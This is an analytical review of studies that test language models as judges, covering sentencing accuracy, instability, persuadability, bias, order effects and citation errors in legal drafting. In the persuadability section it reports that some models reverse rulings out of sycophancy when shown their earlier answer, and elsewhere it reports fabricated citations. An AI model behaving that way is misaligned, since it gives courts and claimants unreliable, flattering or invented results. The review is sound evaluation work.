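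Guessing is only one possible explanation for the judges' 52%, which is also close to chance. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, a short summary of their experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. They also noticed some bias towards plaintiffs and found the judges less predictable than expected, even under Wyoming's seemingly clear rule. With only 61 judges, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

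The reference answer is hard to dispute for Wyoming, but for South Dakota it depends on how the standard is read. The researchers' reading is reasonable, since two people from Nebraska have an obvious connection with Nebraska law, though a judge might argue that the place of the accident matters more. Scoring that judge as wrong treats the standard as if it were a rule. GPT-5's 100% score therefore means it always reached the answer the researchers had set, on a question where lawyers could at least agree on a usual answer.

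### Whether departing from the rule is a merit

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, a Ukrainian legal news report, quotes their 2025 argument that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally, socially or politically bad result. On this view, the federal judges in the war-crimes case had learned something from experience that the students had not, a point Posner made in an April 2026 lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

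University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* also reports his explanation for the models' formalism. Models learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" that the law led to the result. These opinions seldom mention that the judge felt sorry for someone or worried about how a higher court would react. A model trained on them will reproduce the official reasons and may miss the considerations that actually influenced the judges.

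The explanation is plausible, but the experiments only weakly support the claim that human departures are wise. In the war-crimes case, the judges responded to how likeable the defendant seemed, which is different from noticing that a rule has an unjust effect. An unlikeable defendant can be the victim of a bad precedent, and a judge who follows her sympathies will be less likely to help him.

The car-accident case supports the claim even less. If the judges had departed from the law to avoid hardship, the more sympathetic party should have won more often, but it did not. Posner himself said that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors. Some departures may have been deliberate uses of the discretion South Dakota's standard allows, but at least some were mistakes, and a single percentage does not show how many were of each kind.

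A better test would include one version of the case where the rule produces an ordinary result and another where it produces a plainly unjust one. A wise judge would depart from the rule only in the unjust version, a careless judge would depart about equally often in both, and a strict formalist would never depart. Neither of these studies varied how unjust the rule's effect was, so they can't show how often judges use their discretion well.

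The value of formalism also depends on the task. In their post on *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran suggest that a formalist model could be useful where strict application of rules is desirable, but they doubt there are many such cases. They may be right about appeals before federal judges, but benefits agencies and licensing offices apply fixed limits and dates to large numbers of files.

### Sentences compared with an average

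In criminal sentencing, the law usually sets a range and the judge chooses within it, so there is usually no single correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) therefore used judges' sentences as the reference. 123 retired judges proposed sentences for two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same offenders under three kinds of instruction: the task alone, the task with a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and all the models were closer to the judges' average sentence than the typical judge was.

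The study concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence and calls the average a conservative benchmark. It argues that a model that does better on this benchmark is closer to any plausible correct sentence, and suggests that properly instructed models can sentence more accurately than judges.

This argument can fail when the judges' average is not the right sentence. Suppose three judges propose 3, 5 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 3, 1 and 4 years, or about 2.7 on average. A model that proposes 7 years differs from it by only 1, so it does better than the typical judge on this measure. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 4 years, whereas the judges are wrong by 0, 2 and 7 years, or 3 on average.

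The argument is still partly right. A model that proposed exactly 6 years, the judges' average, could never do worse, on average, than a judge picked at random, because averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions. But it doesn't cancel errors that the judges share. If all of them punish a certain kind of offender too harshly, the average is too harsh, and a model that matches it will repeat the error while scoring well. Courts could also get the advantage of averaging without AI, by having several judges each propose a sentence independently and taking the average.

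Low variation is also ambiguous, because a program that gave every offender six years would be perfectly consistent. Two cases are not enough to show that a model sentences well. Researchers would need many cases with different facts, and evidence that the model's sentences rise and fall for the right reasons.

A companion pilot, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), comes closer to this by using datasets of real cases. It found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts imposed and were similarly severe overall. This agreement is useful for predicting what a court will do, but it does not show that the courts were right.

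When nobody can name a correct answer, researchers can also ask experts which answer they prefer. Salinas (2026) used this method to compare AI tutors with professors. The experts flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors' as harmful, and their preferences were consistent with one another. But tutoring a student has lower stakes than sentencing an offender, and expert preference has the same weakness as Volokh's persuasion test.

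### A judgment for the examiners

An examining board provides a more demanding comparison because it marks the written judgment as well as the outcome. Candidates for the Polish National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass a knowledge test and then write a judgment on a set of facts. The office that supports the chamber wanted to know whether models could help its members, so Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model.

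The knowledge test has 50 questions with three options each, so guessing would give about 17 correct answers. For the written part, human candidates have 120 minutes to analyse a case. Karp and colleagues prepared with material from five earlier examinations, tried the models with and without a searchable collection of legal texts, and chose the set-ups that worked best. The official committee then assessed the models' work.

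The models did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none of them passed the written part. The problems included fabrications, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak reasoning. Karp and colleagues describe a similar result in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar examination but did much worse at drafting a legal petition. Multiple-choice performance is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can write a judgment.

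The Polish failure may not apply to current models. GPT-4.1, which failed there, scored 50% on choice of law, where GPT-5 later scored 100%. The Polish result is most useful as a warning about method, because the models seemed to do fairly well on earlier examinations during preparation but failed when the committee marked a new one.

Karp and colleagues also had models grade the written work against a reference answer, and these grades often diverged from the committee's. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, however, reports a very high correlation between Posner's grades and ChatGPT's. The findings are compatible because correlation measures whether two graders rank papers similarly. A grader that added 20 points to every paper would match the professor's ranking perfectly and still pass candidates who should fail. A court deciding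 whether a draft is good enough to use needs the pass mark to be right as well as the ranking.

### Right results and good reasoning

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave 30 of the court's cases on freedom of expression, published from April 2025 onwards, to GPT-5.4 and compared the model's results and reasoning with the court's. Three senior law students rated the model's reasoning in 22 of the cases.

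In these cases the court asks, in order, whether the state interfered with someone's expression, and whether the interference was authorised by law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Raina and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction. The first asked only for an assessment and a decision, the second set out the four steps as an expert had described them, and the third had the model work out the steps from the court's guide.

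With the simplest instruction, GPT-5.4 agreed with the court in 82% of cases, and with each of the other instructions it agreed in 77%. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. GPT-5.4's best result was 18 of 22, one case more. The overall figure also doesn't show how the model did in the five cases the state won. A model that leans towards "violation" will make most of its mistakes in those cases, and Raina and colleagues warn that it could systematically misjudge justified restrictions. The car-accident test avoided this problem because its design made each answer correct equally often.

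The expert's instructions raised the students' rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 but did not improve the model's accuracy. Across all the rated answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct result was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correct predictions averaged 4.27 for thoroughness and wrong ones 4.20, so a reviewer who trusted the more thorough-looking opinions would have gained almost nothing in accuracy. With so few cases, and with most ratings near the top of the scale, a modest relationship may have gone undetected.

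In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model's opinion looked thorough but missed the practical reason for the court's decision. The court accepted the restriction as proportionate because prison staff cannot reasonably check large quantities of loose pages for hidden messages. Given the expert's instructions, the model analysed at length whether the restriction had a legal basis. It relied partly on a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned, and wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness. That finding would have settled the case, but the model moved on to the next step without making it.

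Part of this was due to missing information. The court treated the restriction as lawful because the parties had not disputed it, and the model was not given their submissions. Every paragraph of the facts that the model cited existed, and it found most of the paragraphs the court had relied on, though it cited about 21 per case while the court cited 13. A reviewer who checked only the references could therefore easily have approved a weak argument.

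Raina and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rate the reasoning. These models agreed with one another more than with the law students, and their ratings of thoroughness correlated only weakly with the students' (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement among several AI graders may therefore reflect shared preferences. However, the students were not independent experts, and they also disagreed over exact scores.

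### Clean files, known cases and older models

In all these tests, the model receives a file that someone else has already organized. The facts in the human-rights cases averaged about 5,000 words and came from the court's own judgments. Judges wrote them after hearing both sides and had already decided which facts to include. GPT-5.4 also received a list of the precedents the court had cited. The equivalent in the late benefits appeal would be a statement of facts that already included the phone call, along with a reference to the rule on misleading advice. A high score on such a file is weak evidence that a model would find the call in a claimant's letter.

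The tests also did not include live witnesses. A model might read a transcript well, but these experiments give no evidence that it can tell which of two drivers is lying about the speed of a car. They cover disputes on settled facts, like the one in which Judge McNall used AI, but not the many ordinary trials in which the facts are disputed.

The answers may also already be in the model's training data. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised human-rights cases, especially famous ones, so they chose recent cases. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025 and could still include about half of them. The war-crimes appeal is a real case, and Klerman and Spamann described the fictitious car-accident case in print years before GPT-5 appeared. Memorising a single answer would not have produced 100%, because the answer changes between versions,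 but a published explanation of the two states' approaches could have helped.

Running a model many times on one case does not test it on other cases. The 61 federal judges were 61 different decision-makers, whereas a hundred answers from GPT-5 all come from one. If GPT-5 has learned this area of law well, it will be right all hundred times but may still fail on contracts or asylum. The stability of its answers also depends on the question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and out of step with human judgments.

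The newest model that decides cases in any of these studies is GPT-5.4. There appears to be no published test of adjudication with a model released since the middle of 2026. Newer models appear in other legal rankings, such as Vals AI's *Legal Bench*, which lists a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled 0731 with a score of 77.71%. But that benchmark consists of separate legal reasoning tasks, and a model can do well on them without deciding a whole case. Given the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on choice of law, old failures are weak evidence about current models, and old successes may not carry over either.

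Raina and colleagues point out that older cases are safe to use only with older models, while few decided cases are recent enough to be absent from the newest models' training data. A tribunal is better placed to run these tests because it holds complete, unpublished files. It could give a model the raw papers from cases it has just decided, before the rulings are published. It could then compare the model's answers with the rulings, and the model's score with that of a program that always gives the most common answer. Its judges could review the disagreements without knowing which answer was the model's, and sort them into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the tribunal and cases that could reasonably have gone either way.

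## Hard cases and hidden value choices

Most of the tests described so far scored a model against a reference answer. Hard cases have no reference answer, but researchers can still change a detail that should not matter and check whether the ruling changes. They can ask the same question twice, let the other side speak first, give one party a better advocate, or change the defendant from male to female. If the ruling changes, something besides the facts and the law affected it, but a ruling that stays the same is not necessarily right.

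### The same question, twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models the same legal questions repeatedly, changing nothing between runs. They collected 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which a three-judge panel had split two to one, a sign that the question was hard. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case to about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make the cases harder for other models to recognise. Three models then answered each question 20 times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

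Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, so a smaller share of individual rulings were due to chance than these figures suggest. Still, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin, and whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench.

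Unlike the coin, the models gave reasons. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides, and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, the legal test was whether a restriction went further than necessary. The models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not, and ruled accordingly. Someone who read only one of those answers would have no reason to suspect that the next run might reach the opposite result.

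The models' answers matched the real court's decision in 46% to 54% of runs, which is unsurprising because the questions had divided the judges. The answers matched one another far more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. This may be because models trained on similar text share a leaning. o1's summaries may also have favoured one side in some cases, which would have pushed all three models the same way.

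### Open to argument, but not ruled by the better advocate

A judge has to be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if she never changes her mind. But if she always sides with the better advocate, whoever can afford that advocate wins. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where models fall between these extremes. They define persuadability as how far the outcome depends on the advocate's skill instead of the merits.

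Suttle and Lillis used 15 split appellate decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. The advocate saw the facts and the legal question, and for half of the arguments it also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of step-by-step reasoning. A judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

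Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if the arguments made no difference, each would win about half the time. Persuadability is how far an advocate's win rate is from 50%. If two advocates win m1 and m2 of their n trials against each other, it equals |m1 − m2| / 2n, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. For example, if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25.

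All the judge models were persuadable. Averaged across pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table shows results for five of the judge models, with advocates that had seen only the facts and the legal question. The last two columns come from follow-up trials.

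| Judge model | Highest win rate of one advocate over another | Results that changed when the two sides swapped order | Rulings that changed after one argument for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

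GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability score in the first column, but the other columns suggest that it could hardly tell the arguments apart. Its ruling changed in more than half of the trials when the sides swapped places, and a single argument for the other side usually reversed it. A low persuadability score can therefore mean that a model holds to its own view or that it is close to guessing. Suttle and Lillis think the first explanation fits the larger models better.

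Across all 20 set-ups, swapping the order changed between 11% and 58% of results. Some of these changes are due to chance. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer 8% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. The 11% in the table falls within that range. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its less common answer only 3% of the time, and swapping the order changed 18% of its results, so the order clearly mattered.

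Being persuadable is not a flaw if the better advocate wins by making a better legal point. In the late benefits appeal, a lawyer who knows that misleading advice can amount to good cause should win more often than one who only describes the sister's illness. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They had an advocate model argue against itself, with one version seeing the arguments from the real case and the other seeing only the facts. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rates ranged only from 51% to 68%, and only one result was statistically significant on its own. Persuadability was also usually higher in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so this too suggests that they respond partly to legal content. How much of their persuadability is due to content rather than form remains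 unknown.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case. They chose the same argument in 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Like the judge models, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The models evidently respond to something the graduates did not value. Because the graduates barely agreed with each other, these results do not show whose judgment was better.

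In another follow-up trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 11% of the time when it read an argument for the other side without seeing its earlier answer, and 55% of the time when the conversation also included that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, models' tendency to go along with the user. GPT-5.1 did not behave this way, but with some models, a judge who objects to a draft ruling may get the opposite one simply because she objected.

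No experienced judges took part, so nobody knows whether they would be less persuadable than the models. Suttle and Lillis say that how much persuadability is too much is a political question, which depends partly on how the justice system should treat less able people. Even a 60% advantage for the better advocate is serious for a claimant who writes her own two pages in poor English when the agency has a lawyer.

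### Personal details, order and status

Unlike better advocacy, which has at least some connection with the merits of a case, the judge's age has none. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, including the judge's age, the defendant's sex and wealth, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They took 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases and rewrote the relevant passages to test 161 values of these factors, producing 177,100 versions. They left out cases in which a factor could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

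On average, changing a factor changed the model's output in 15% to 18% of the documents. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since models can give different answers to the same question. The test for bias is stricter because it counts only changes that go consistently in one direction. At the least random setting, 14 of 15 models showed more biases than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one. Women generally received shorter sentences where sex had an effect, and people registered as rural residents received longer sentences where household registration had an effect. Earlier research found similar patterns in human decisions.

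Models whose prison sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, perhaps because a model that learns to imitate past sentences also learns the bias in them. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning, and on average they missed the real sentence by more than five years. The effects may differ in current models.

The order of the evidence matters, as does the order of the advocates. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and in some trials they also gave a provisional rating after the first passage. The human ratings used for comparison came from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence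 lawyers.

| Who rated guilt | Final rating, evidence of innocence last | Final rating, evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, after a provisional rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, after a provisional rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, after a provisional rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

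The last passage influenced both models and the people more than the first did, though GPT-5.2 was much steadier than the people. Giving a provisional rating widened the gap for all of them, so a tribunal that asks a model for an early assessment may distort its later one. Telling the models to act as legal experts did not reliably reduce the effect, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect larger. The last item does not always have the most influence, however. When models played jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), their early impressions tended to stick.

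Liu (2026) examined how sympathy and status affect models' judgments in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. People rate someone's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale after that person suffers a minor harm. The five models tested raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Status generally affected the models less than it affects people. When an expert witness came from Ohio State University instead of Yale, the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was rose by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for people. In a discrimination case, the models awarded roughly one and a half to three times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with about three times as much for people.

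This is weak evidence. Liu used about ten answers per version, and the human figures come from other studies with different scenarios. A prestigious employer may also pay higher salaries, which could legitimately increase the damages. The result on victims is about ratings of character rather than rulings, so it is consistent with the formalism GPT-4o showed in the war-crimes appeal.

### Two competent drafts of one late appeal

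These experiments detect a leaning by comparing many answers. In a single case, the same leaning can appear as ordinary drafting choices. The late benefits appeal, with a few details added, is an example. The claimant relied on her sister's illness, a confusing phone call to the agency and her poor English. Suppose the agency's log records her call on day 50, but not what anyone said.

Suppose also that there are two earlier rulings. In the "letter case", a tribunal refused a late appeal by a claimant who had misread a correct letter. In the "phone case", it allowed one because an official had given the claimant the wrong date by phone. The rules do not say who should lose when the content of a call is uncertain. A model could write either of these drafts:

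> **Refusal.** The claimant filed 15 days late. Her sister left hospital with 39 days of the appeal period remaining. The claimant phoned the agency on day 50 and says she understood that she should wait for a form. The log does not record this advice, and she must show good cause. She reads little English but could phone for help. As in the letter case, she misunderstood her position. The late appeal cannot proceed. She may file a new application.

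> **Acceptance.** The claimant, who reads little English, phoned the agency ten days before the deadline and understood that she should wait for a form. The log confirms the call, and nothing in it contradicts her account. As in the phone case, she relied on what she believed an official had told her. Her sister's time in hospital helps explain why she had not acted sooner. She has shown good cause, and the late appeal may proceed to a hearing.

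Both drafts mention the hospital stay, the phone call and the claimant's poor English, so neither contains the omission that made the earlier summary misleading. They differ in four choices:

| Value choice | Refusal | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts come first | The delay and the 39 remaining days | Her poor English and the call |
| How to resolve the doubt about the call | Against the claimant, who has to show good cause | Against the agency, which kept an incomplete log |
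| Which precedent counts as similar | The letter case, because she misunderstood | The phone case, because she relied on a call |
| Which remedy to offer | A new application | A hearing of the late appeal |

No rule determines which fact should come first, but the order affects how a reader sees the claimant. Readers of the refusal first see someone who missed a deadline and then made excuses, while readers of the acceptance first see someone who asked for help in time.

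A tribunal could reasonably resolve the doubt either way, depending on which mistake it thinks is worse. Believing every claimant would let in some people who weren't misled, while requiring proof would shut out some who did get bad advice, because the agency controls the only record of the call.

The choice of precedent depends on which similarity matters. The claimant misunderstood something, as in the letter case, and relied on a phone call, as in the phone case. If a search tool finds only one of these cases, that may settle the choice before the model starts writing. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) shows that the facts of retrieved cases and their recorded outcomes pushed the model's decisions in opposite directions.

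The remedy is easy to overlook because it comes at the end. A new application could cost the claimant payments for the months she has already waited, even though it sounds generous. Both drafts omit a middle course, which is to ask the official who took the call what was said, and then decide.

Both drafts also depend on an unstated choice about what it means for an agency to mislead someone. It could mean that an official said something false, or that an official said something true that a person with little English was likely to misunderstand. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that asking a model what a contested term means assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would normally compare several possible meanings and justify choosing one, so that others could criticise the choice or appeal against it.

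A checker looking for mistakes would pass both drafts. The two precedents exist, the drafts describe them accurately, the dates are consistent, and every statement about the claimant matches the file. A lawyer would find that both drafts apply the right standard, just as the expert found no unsound analysis in the models' contradictory answers. If the claimant or the agency appealed, a higher tribunal might uphold either draft as a lawful use of discretion.

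Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably expose the choice either. Raina and colleagues point out that much of GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden text that users pay for but never see. Human judges make the same kinds of choices, sometimes without noticing, but a judge who signs the refusal without having seen the acceptance has not made these choices herself.

### One model, thousands of decisions

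Agencies have the most to gain from AI where they have many similar files. Linna and Linna think that models can already work well in simple, high-volume cases that depend on only a few points. But some hard cases arrive mixed in with the simple ones.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 late appeals a year and 2,000 of them are close. A hundred officials, some lenient and some strict, might together allow 1,000 of the close ones. A model that leans towards refusal might allow 700. If the model always resolves doubts about phone calls against the claimant, the 300 people who lose out will mostly be those who relied on the phone, including many who read little English.

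A model can have such a leaning even if its answers are unstable. If it refuses a certain kind of appeal in 14 runs out of 20, each claimant's result depends partly on luck, but across thousands of cases about 70% will fail. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer would remove the luck but strengthen the leaning, because nearly all of these appeals would then fail.

Using models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and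 colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked some wrong answers as correct because it had made the same mistakes. A court that used one good model to draft and another to check would therefore miss some mistakes that both models make.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so good human recruiters would all have rejected them too. Still, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that a scoring rule that suits each decision-maker can leave everyone worse off when they all use it.

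None of this evidence comes from legal decisions, and hard cases have no wrong answers to count. But the concern still applies to appeals. If a tribunal and the body above it both use models with the same leaning, a claimant may lose twice for the same reason, and the second ruling will look like independent confirmation of the first.

The supplier has influence too. A commercial model usually works under standing instructions that its users may not see, and the supplier can replace it on its own schedule. Suttle and Lillis had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in their follow-up trials because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. Such a change can matter, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed different order effects. An agency that accepts an update halfway through the year may treat claimants in July differently from those in June, although neither the law nor its own policy has changed.

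An instruction can change a model's decisions without mentioning an outcome. When Bessis and colleagues asked models for expertise, care or justification, the models' average guilt ratings changed. A supplier might tell its model to avoid findings that the record does not support. In the late appeal, that sensible-sounding instruction would resolve the doubt about the phone call against the claimant.

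Users could probably also steer a model's decisions more deliberately. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), leading models predicted judges' rulings from profiles that described their legal philosophy but did not identify them. Such models could probably follow an instruction to rule as a judge with a given philosophy would, though the experiment did not test this.

### Measuring and correcting a leaning

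Defenders of AI can reply, with good reason, that one model's leaning is easier to find and correct than the leanings of a hundred judges. No group of judges could work through the 177,100 versions that Hu and colleagues created. When the agency finds a leaning, one change to the system can correct it in every later case, whereas each official would need separate training. Some corrections are also simple. For example, the agency could run every case with the evidence in both orders and pass it to an official if the results differ.

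But testers find only the leanings they look for. A list of factors for criminal sentencing would not include whether a claimant had relied on a phone call, so somebody who knows benefits cases would have to suggest it. Correcting a leaning can also be harder than finding it, as it was in the order experiment, where instructions failed. Retraining might work better, but an agency that rents a closed model may need the supplier to do it.

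Someone also has to decide what the corrected model should do. The defendant's sex should obviously have no effect, but there is no neutral way to treat uncertain phone calls. If the agency finds that its model allows 35% of close late appeals and its officials allow 50%, it cannot assume the officials' rate is right just because people produced it. The agency has to choose how much benefit of the doubt to give claimants. If it publishes that choice, claimants can challenge it, which they could hardly do with the unrecorded habits of a hundred officials.

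## Why long legal documents are hard to check

An official can compare a one-sentence summary with a claimant's two-page letter in a few minutes, but many legal documents are far longer. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected 245 briefs from US federal appeal courts. The longest had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each citation in that brief would need about 83 hours. To verify a long ruling, bill or regulation, the reviewer also has to follow its definitions and cross-references and look for anything that is missing.

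### Definitions and cross-references

Legal drafters usually define a term once and then rely on the definition throughout the document. An invented regulation on late benefits appeals might contain these two lines:

> **Section 2.** "Official advice" means advice that an official gives in writing or by phone.
>
> **Section 40.** A claimant who appeals late because of misleading official advice has good cause.

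If someone deletes "or by phone" from section 2, section 40 no longer covers the claimant who phoned the agency on day 50, or anyone else who got bad advice by phone. The wording of section 40 hasn't changed, so a reviewer who reads only that section will find nothing wrong. If she reads only section 2, she may think the deletion is harmless tidying. To see its effect, she has to find every clause that uses the defined term, including clauses in other regulations that borrow the definition.

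Cross-references cause a similar problem. If section 40 began with "subject to section 31", the reviewer would also have to read section 31, because it could cancel the excuse.

### Errors in the text and omissions

Fabrications are what *From Process to Evidence* calls errors of commission, which are present in the text and can be looked up. A single search may expose an invented case, but a false description of a real case takes longer to check. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford University study of legal research tools, points out that the user has to open the source, read and understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the statement it supposedly supports. In one answer, the tool Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as good law and cited a California ruling for it. The ruling is real, but in it the court overturned the rule.

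*From Process to Evidence* argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. Its example is AI-generated filings that ignore a controlling appellate ruling, which a New York judge has called a major problem.

A reviewer who knows that officials must consider a claimant's language skills can notice when a summary doesn't mention them. But she can't tell from the summary whether the model left out the claimant's difficulties with English or there were none to report, so she still has to search the file. A checklist of required topics shortens that search, but only for the topics on it.

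For lawyers who cannot redo everything, *From Process to Evidence* suggests options such as using AI only for the parts of a task they can verify, or checking what they can and accepting some risk on the rest.

### The chance of finding every error

Suppose a draft ruling contains 20 errors and a reviewer finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Her chance of finding all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and on average she misses two. For a 95% chance of finding all 20, she would need to find each error with probability 0.997. If a second, equally good reviewer worked independently of her, both would miss a given error only 1% of the time, so together they would find all 20 with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

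The assumption of independence doesn't account for some errors being harder to find than others. A reviewer who always finds 18 easy errors and always misses two subtle ones also averages 90%, but will never find all 20. A colleague with the same training may well miss the same two.

Reviewers' performance also varies from day to day. Someone who finds every error on nine days out of ten, and none on the tenth because she is exhausted, has the same 90% average and a 90% chance of a perfect check. A 90% detection rate can therefore mean any chance of a perfect check from zero to 90%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally important, although missing the deletion of "or by phone" could do more harm than missing 19 wrong page numbers.

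### Error rates of legal research tools

The Stanford study tested three legal research tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Westlaw's tool also gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers take longer to check and contain more statements that could be wrong.

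These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, say their tools have improved significantly since then.

Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions in July. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, all higher than a control group of lawyers working without generative AI. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

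Graders could give partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The sample may also make the industry look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies stayed out and at least one took part but kept its results private. Vals also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. The published results do not include Lexis or Westlaw, so they don't show whether those tools have improved.

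Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, the best 2024 version of GPT-4o fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two fabricated ones. These rates cover only cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match, so false descriptions of real cases would be additional errors. Newer models may do better, but the rise after 2024 shows that a later model is not always more reliable.

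### Error rates of long summaries

There are few figures on how often AI summaries of long legal files are faulty. The Home Office's figure of 9% covers only summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which are one part of an asylum file.

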